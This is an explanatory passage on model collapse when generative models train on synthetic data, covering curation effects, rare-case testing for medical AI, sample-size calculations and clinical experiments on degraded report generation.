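Image quality also improved as the number of equally weighted preferences increased. But a preference that determined 30% of selections had almost no lasting effect. A 30–70 mixture of two categories would have an entropy of about 0.61, so the minority preference had much less effect than the theory predicts for clearly different preferences.

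The researchers also retrained a small language model for 30 rounds, using one AI model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. Selecting for only one made the other worse. Alternating between them kept both at a reasonable level and preserved more variety in wording. No people made selections in these experiments, and disagreements among human raters are less regular than the differences between two fixed scoring rules.

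Developers can also protect rare outputs directly. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a method that keeps answers that are both good and rare. A simpler method is a quota, such as keeping the same share of acceptable reports for every disease. But a quota protects only the categories someone has listed, and common variants can still crowd out unusual ones within a category, as may have happened with the handwritten digits.

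### When models learn from one another

The models described so far learned only from their own output and real data. Models trained on web data also learn from text and images that other companies' models produced and other users selected. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) found in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that, in this setting, stronger curation can make a model less aligned with its own users' preferences.

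Researchers trained two image models that learned partly from each other. An automatic colour score stood in for users, favouring warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. They then gave the warm model 2,000 extra curated images per round, raising the curated share of its training data from 50% to 60%. The extra images made its output warmer, as intended, when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the other model. At higher shares, they made its output less warm, because many of them reflected the opposite preference.

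Curation can also backfire even when the added material is what users want. Suppose people choose the clearest captions for pictures, and these tend to be short. An image model trained on short captions may draw vaguer pictures, and the caption model trained on those pictures may then write vaguer captions. If this indirect loss is larger than the direct gain, selecting more strongly for clarity makes the captions less clear.

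Zhang and colleagues show that if each model gets enough real data to keep the system stable, adding synthetic data changes alignment by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share, compared with training only on real data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) also finds that real data limits drift in networks of models.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes shift in response to what the models produce. If people come to like what they see most often, those who used to choose a style will stop choosing it as it becomes rare, and it will disappear faster than in calculations that assume fixed preferences.

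## Testing rare cases to detect collapse early

A test for lost rare cases needs far more rare examples than a random sample contains. Before seeing the results, the developer also has to decide how large a loss is unacceptable.

### Why averages hide the loss

Suppose a lung condition makes up 0.5% of a hospital's cases, and a software update lowers the detection rate for that condition from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.005 × 40, or 0.2 percentage points. If the hospital tests the software on 2,000 random cases and about 95% of the results are right, chance alone can move the score by about one point either way, which is enough to hide the drop.

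That test contains only about ten patients with the condition. Someone who looked at them separately might notice if the software went from detecting eight to detecting four, but a smaller loss would be hard to see. Software with a true detection rate of 80% will find six or fewer of ten cases about 12% of the time, and software whose rate has fallen to 70% will do so about 35% of the time.

Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The weak subsets tended to be rare, poorly labelled and hard to recognise. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises testing each relevant subset separately, including patient groups and scanner types.

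An average score can improve even while a model's predictions narrow. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own output for ten generations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2's perplexity on real text improved from 30.9 to 23.0 in the first two generations. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and over the same period the entropy of GPT-2's predictions on a fixed set of prompts fell from 3.48 to 2.64. By the tenth generation, perplexity had risen to 208.

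### Building and using the test

A test for lost rare cases has six steps:

1. Experts in the field list the rare groups that matter, such as uncommon diseases or patients with unusual anatomy.
2. The developer collects real examples of each group and keeps them out of all training data.
3. The test includes many more of these examples than a random sample would, and the developer reweights the results to calculate overall accuracy.
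4. Every new model generation takes the test before anyone uses it or trains another model on its output.
5. Before testing, the developer writes down how large a fall in each group will trigger action.
6. If a result crosses that threshold, the developer stops the update or returns to an earlier model.

Reweighting multiplies the accuracy in each group by that group's share of real cases and adds up the results. Suppose a test has 1,500 ordinary cases and 300 cases of the lung condition, which makes up 0.5% of real cases. A model that gets 95% of the ordinary cases right and detects 80% of the lung cases has a raw score of 92.5% and a reweighted score of 0.995 × 95% + 0.005 × 80%, or 94.9%. If detection of the condition falls to 40%, the raw score drops to 85.8% but the reweighted score only drops to 94.7%. The reweighted score correctly describes the average patient but barely reflects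 the drop in detection, so the developer also has to report the condition's own detection rate.

Xie and Hu suggest green, amber and red thresholds for each measure. Amber means more caution is needed. Red starts a four-step plan: use less synthetic data, generate more varied text, add real data, and finally return to the last stable version. For software already in use, a hospital should restore the last stable version first, because patients would otherwise depend on the damaged model while the developer tried the other steps.

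Acting early may also reduce the training and real data needed for recovery. Zhang tried to repair a small language model at several points in one run. A short round of training with 0.5% real data reduced perplexity to 57 in the fourth generation but only to 124 in the eighth. Four times as much training, with 10% real data, brought perplexity below 40 in both generations.

Medical device regulation already allows for such thresholds. In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that a company with an authorised plan can make the updates listed in it without a new submission, provided the updates meet the plan's acceptance criteria. If those criteria covered only overall accuracy, the update in the lung example could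 pass. A manufacturer could prevent this by adding a minimum detection rate for each rare group.

### How many cases a group needs

The number of cases depends mainly on how small a fall the developer wants to notice. If the old model detects a share p₁ of cases and the new one a share p₂, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting both apparent falls and apparent improvements. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, known as 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 cases per generation.

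| Detection falls from 80% to | Cases of the condition needed | Random patients needed to find them, if 0.5% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | about 1,090 | about 218,000 |
| 70% | about 290 | about 58,000 |
| 60% | about 80 | about 16,000 |
| 40% | about 20 | about 4,000 |

The formula assumes that the two models are tested on different cases. Testing both on the same cases usually requires fewer cases, because it removes differences in how hard the cases are. Suppose 15% of all cases go from detected to missed and 5% go from missed to detected. The detection rate again falls by ten points, but about 155 cases now give 80% power.

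For some diseases, no hospital has that many cases. With 40 separate cases for each model, a test has 80% power only if the detection rate falls from 80% to about 52% or lower. Several hospitals could pool their cases, or experts could group conditions that look alike, although grouping can hide a drop in detection for one of the conditions.

### Measures that can give a warning

The detection rate for each group is the most direct measure, but it requires labelled cases. An easier check is to take real text about rare subjects and measure how much probability the model assigns to the words people used.

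Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, compared rare and frequent words using OPT-125m and abstracts of language research written after the model's original training. Each generation trained on 30% new human text and 70% output from the previous generation. When the correct word was rare, later generations typically gave it about 62% of the probability that a model trained only on human text did. For frequent words, the figure was 81%. In these runs, each generation started again from the original model. When each generation instead continued training the previous one, the figure for rare words was about 44% and still falling.

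Developers can also count how many rare words or findings survive in the training data, a measure Le calls rare-word coverage. A simple word-counting model trained only on its own output kept 20% of the rare words from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* after 12 generations. When 30% of the training text was real, it kept 75%. A calculation of how many rare words would be lost by chance predicted these results to within three percentage points, so rare-word coverage well below such a prediction suggests that something other than chance is removing them. In one case, a filter that kept the text most similar to human writing reduced rare-word coverage to 2%.

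Higher coverage doesn't always mean a better model. A filter that favoured rare words raised coverage from 20% to 56%, but the resulting model predicted human text worse than one trained without a filter. The filter had also kept the mistakes around the rare words.

Some measures of collapse need neither labels nor a list of rare cases. Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, in *Learning by Surprise*, gave four language models 1,000 real prompts that had never appeared in training. They measured how often a model put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. These near-certain predictions became more common over ten rounds of training on model output. However, the measure can't show which subjects a model has lost.

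The same experiment shows that a poor measure of variety can mislead. By the fifth round, one model answered a prompt about a Bulgarian church by repeating "The church is a". Yet after the tenth round, the average variety score for Wikipedia text had fallen by only 8.7%. The score is adjusted for the number of different words in a text, so a text that repeats the same four words equally often gets the highest possible score.

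Zhang's entropy measure gave earlier warnings, though how early depends on the thresholds. In five runs with a small model, entropy fell below half its starting value a median of two generations before perplexity exceeded five times its minimum. But in the GPT-2 run, perplexity had already more than doubled from its minimum by the time entropy fell below half. Entropy also fell below half in a GPT-2 run with 10% real data, where perplexity stayed below 35. So a fall in entropy is a reason to test rare cases, but weak evidence for abandoning a model.

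Developers can also screen text before training on it. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) combined vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences, and disagreement between three small models into one score. They set the threshold by scoring human-written text and choosing how many false alarms to accept. A simpler threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended. Legal and clinical documents are naturally repetitive, so each field needs its own threshold. The experiments were small, and the method drops the most extreme documents before averaging, which may remove the rare material a developer is looking for.

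### Testing many groups again and again

Testing more groups produces more false alarms. With the 5% limit above, each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a fall when the model hasn't changed. Across twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

The simplest correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 groups, this lowers the chance of falsely reporting a fall to 0.125% per group. But a test with 290 cases then has only about a 41% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, and raising that chance back to 80% takes about 550 cases per group.

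A developer could instead retest any group that shows a fall, using another 290 cases. The chance of a false fall in both tests is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06% per group. Both tests would detect a real ten-point fall about 64% of the time, more often than the stricter single test. This also suits a system with amber and red thresholds, since a fall in the first test can trigger the retest and a fall in the second can stop the update. However, the retest needs new cases, which are hard to find for a rare disease.

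Small losses can also accumulate over many updates. If a hospital accepts any model no more than three points worse than the last, ten updates could lower a detection rate from 80% to 50% without breaking the rule. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this bio-creep and reports that it happened regularly in simulations when approval policies had no guaranteed limit on errors. Policies with such limits controlled bio-creep and still approved most useful updates.

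Comparing every new model with both the first approved model and the latest approved one makes a gradual decline easier to see. The comparison is still imperfect because patients and equipment also change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual methods for controlling errors over repeated tests assume that the data keeps coming from the same distribution. If a hospital buys a new scanner, it should run the old model on the new images too, to separate the scanner's effect from the update's.

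### Medical models trained on their own output

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when medical models learn from records that earlier models wrote. They first trained each model on real records. For each of the next four generations, they restarted from the original general-purpose model and trained it only on the previous generation's output. This separated damage caused by the data from damage caused by training one model for longer.

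One model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. The images stayed the same in every generation, but each new model was trained on reports written by the previous one. False reassurance (reporting "no acute findings" when a serious abnormality was present) rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. By the fourth generation, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique, although their average length had hardly changed.

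Even the 40.3% figure understates how much the model missed. Its average detection rate for five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%, so many reports left out an abnormality without saying that nothing was wrong. A hospital that checked only for false reassurance would miss those omissions.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 on 216,307 radiology reports. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample of generated text the researchers examined. Common findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart remained.

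Vocabulary size was a misleading measure in an experiment with 1,000 glaucoma notes and a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The number of different words grew from 11,195 to 37,456, mostly because the model added irrelevant ones, while the frequency of diagnostic terms fell by 78.5%. The terms that distinguish kinds of glaucoma, which doctors need when choosing a treatment, largely vanished. Dilution may explain some of the drop in diagnostic terms, since the researchers counted them per 1,000 words and irrelevant text lowers that rate.

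Counting all medical terms can mislead in the opposite direction. In generated discharge instructions, the number of medical terms more than tripled because the texts had become much longer, but useful instructions, such as when to take a medicine or return to hospital, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words. Developers should therefore track both the number of different terms and how often each appears in a fixed amount of text.

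Adding real data improved perplexity, an average measure, much more than it improved variety. When a quarter of the reports in each generation were real, GPT-2's perplexity on real reports was 8.2, compared with about 5.4 at the start and 211.5 without real data. But the model trained with real data used only 43 different words in its own reports, fewer than the 62 used by the model trained without it. A developer who checked only perplexity would have thought the model had barely deteriorated.

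These experiments show that severe losses can occur, but they can't be used to predict how fast a hospital's records would deteriorate. The models were small by current standards, and the main runs used no real text after the first generation. The researchers also generated text with settings that favour likely words, which speeds up the loss of rare ones.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. An overall safety score falls by 70% in the text but by 55% in a caption, and the scores printed in that caption match the 55% figure. The share of X-rays that the first model called normal is 40.1% in the text and 60% in a caption. Detection of pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis and rises from 34.2% to 95.2% in another.

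The rise in pneumothorax (collapsed lung) may be a counting error. The researchers searched for disease names and, at least when they measured detection rates, looked for a negation in the 30 characters before each name. In "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", "no" comes more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax", so the software would count a normal report as a case. This would explain how 95% of reports seemed to describe pneumothorax while about 95% called the X-ray normal. Developers who count terms should check a sample by hand for such mistakes.

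### Whether term counts or physicians gave the earlier warning

He and colleagues also had two physicians edit 100 discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. Each of 25 patients had four summaries, one from each model generation, and the physicians didn't know which generation had written which. The study calls the model trained on real summaries generation 1 in this experiment but generation 0 elsewhere, so this table counts rounds of training on model output instead.

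| Rounds of training on model output | Different medical terms in clinical notes | Share of discharge summary changed by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 656 | 56.8% |
| 1 | 464 | 65.4% |
| 2 | 379 | 87.6% on average |
| 3 | 303 | 87.6% on average |
| 4 | 222 | not tested |

The 87.6% is a combined average for the second and third rounds. After one round, the number of medical terms fell by 29%, while the physicians' edits increased by less than nine percentage points. That increase could easily be due to chance, because the plausible range for the first model was 46.9% to 66.7%. The edits rose sharply only after the second round, so the drop in medical terms seems to have been a clear warning one generation earlier.

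The comparison is weaker than it looks because the term counts come from 790 notes from several medical specialties, while the edits come from hospital discharge summaries. The 656 may be a count of terms in the real notes, in which case part of the first fall shows only that the model's writing was less varied than the doctors'. Counting terms in the 100 summaries that the physicians edited would give a fairer comparison.

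In the first round, the ratio of distinct words to total words in the clinical notes rose from 0.042 to 0.070, and medical terms made up a slightly larger share of the text. Both changes would have looked like improvements. But perplexity on real notes worsened from 17 to 81, so in this case an average measure did give an early warning.

Physicians can notice problems that don't show up in a word count, such as the wrong dose of a common drug. But the share of text they change is a crude measure of harm. Adding "small pneumothorax on the left" changes little of a report and may save a patient's life, while correcting clumsy sentences can change most of it. Physicians should also record whether each edit fixes a dangerous error.

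### Rare cases that nobody listed

The test can reveal losses only in the groups it includes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the categories in a developer's records. A hospital may record age and sex, for example, but not which X-rays show a chest drain. If a model has learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the drain used to treat it, the model may miss the condition in untreated patients. A breakdown of results by age and sex won't reveal this.

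Experts can look for missing groups by checking what the model's errors have in common. *Hidden Stratification* also found that software that groups similar images can help. If the model scores unusually low on one group, an expert can examine that group and decide whether to add it to the test. Neither method will find a disease that is absent from all the available data.

The Good–Turing estimator can at least indicate how much is missing. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. It estimates the chance that the next case will be of a kind not yet seen:

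unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose experts classify 10,000 random reports and find 120 diagnoses that occur only once. The estimated unseen share is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%. A hospital with 50,000 patients a year could then expect about 600 to have a diagnosis that isn't on the experts' list.

Kinds seen only once were nearly missed, so a large number of them suggests that others were missed entirely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guaranteed limit on the estimate's error. With 10,000 reports and 95% confidence, the estimate is within about five percentage points of the truth, which is a wide margin around 1.2%. Guaranteeing a margin of half a point would take about a million reports. The error is usually much smaller than the limit, because the limit has to hold for every possible distribution.

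Developers can apply the same formula to a model's output. If the unseen share is 1.2% for real reports and 0.3% for an equally large sample of generated reports, the model has probably lost some rare diagnoses, even if nobody can say which ones. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its output. Experts have to check that the diagnoses counted once are real, because misspellings and invented diseases also tend to appear only once.

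The estimate depends on how finely the experts divide the cases. If they count every fracture as one kind, they will find fewer kinds that appear only once than if they separate fractures by bone. The estimate measures how common the missing cases are, but not how dangerous they are. An unseen share of 0.1% may be harmless, or it may include a disease that kills within hours unless a doctor recognises it.

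### Leaked cases and unreliable labels

If a third of the test cases have leaked into the training data and the new model gets them all right, a true detection rate of 40% will look like 60%. Developers are strongly tempted to train on test cases because real examples of rare diseases are also the most useful training data. With 400 known cases, a developer who reserves 290 for testing has only 110 left for training.

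Leaks can also be indirect. An earlier model may have trained on a test report and then written a close paraphrase that ends up in the next model's training data. Searching for exact copies won't find the paraphrase. Developers can reduce the risk by setting aside test cases before they train the first generation, keeping all of a patient's records together in either the training set or the test set, and regularly adding test cases newer than the latest training data.

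New cases also reveal outdated knowledge. Le trained models on statements about where 2,000 invented people lived, and changed 40% of the addresses in each generation. When 30% of the training text was new, models that continued from the previous generation gave an outdated address for 21% of the people. An old answer key would have marked many of those answers correct. In medicine, the same could happen after treatment guidelines change.

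Expert labels also tend to be least reliable where cases are rarest. In a group of 10,000, about 50 people will have the lung condition that affects 0.5% of patients. If radiologists correctly label 80% of those 50 and wrongly give the same label to 1% of the others, they will produce about 40 correct labels and 100 wrong ones.

A second check might reduce the share of wrong labels to 20%, but the remaining errors would still weaken the test. If the model flags 4% of the wrongly labelled cases, a true fall in detection from 80% to 70% will appear as a fall from about 65% to 57%. The developer then needs about 580 cases instead of 290 to detect the fall.

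CT scans and biopsies can correct many labels, but doctors order them mainly when they already suspect something. Cases confirmed this way may therefore be easier than average and make the model look better than it is. The test should also include cases that doctors first missed and confirmed later, when the patient returned.
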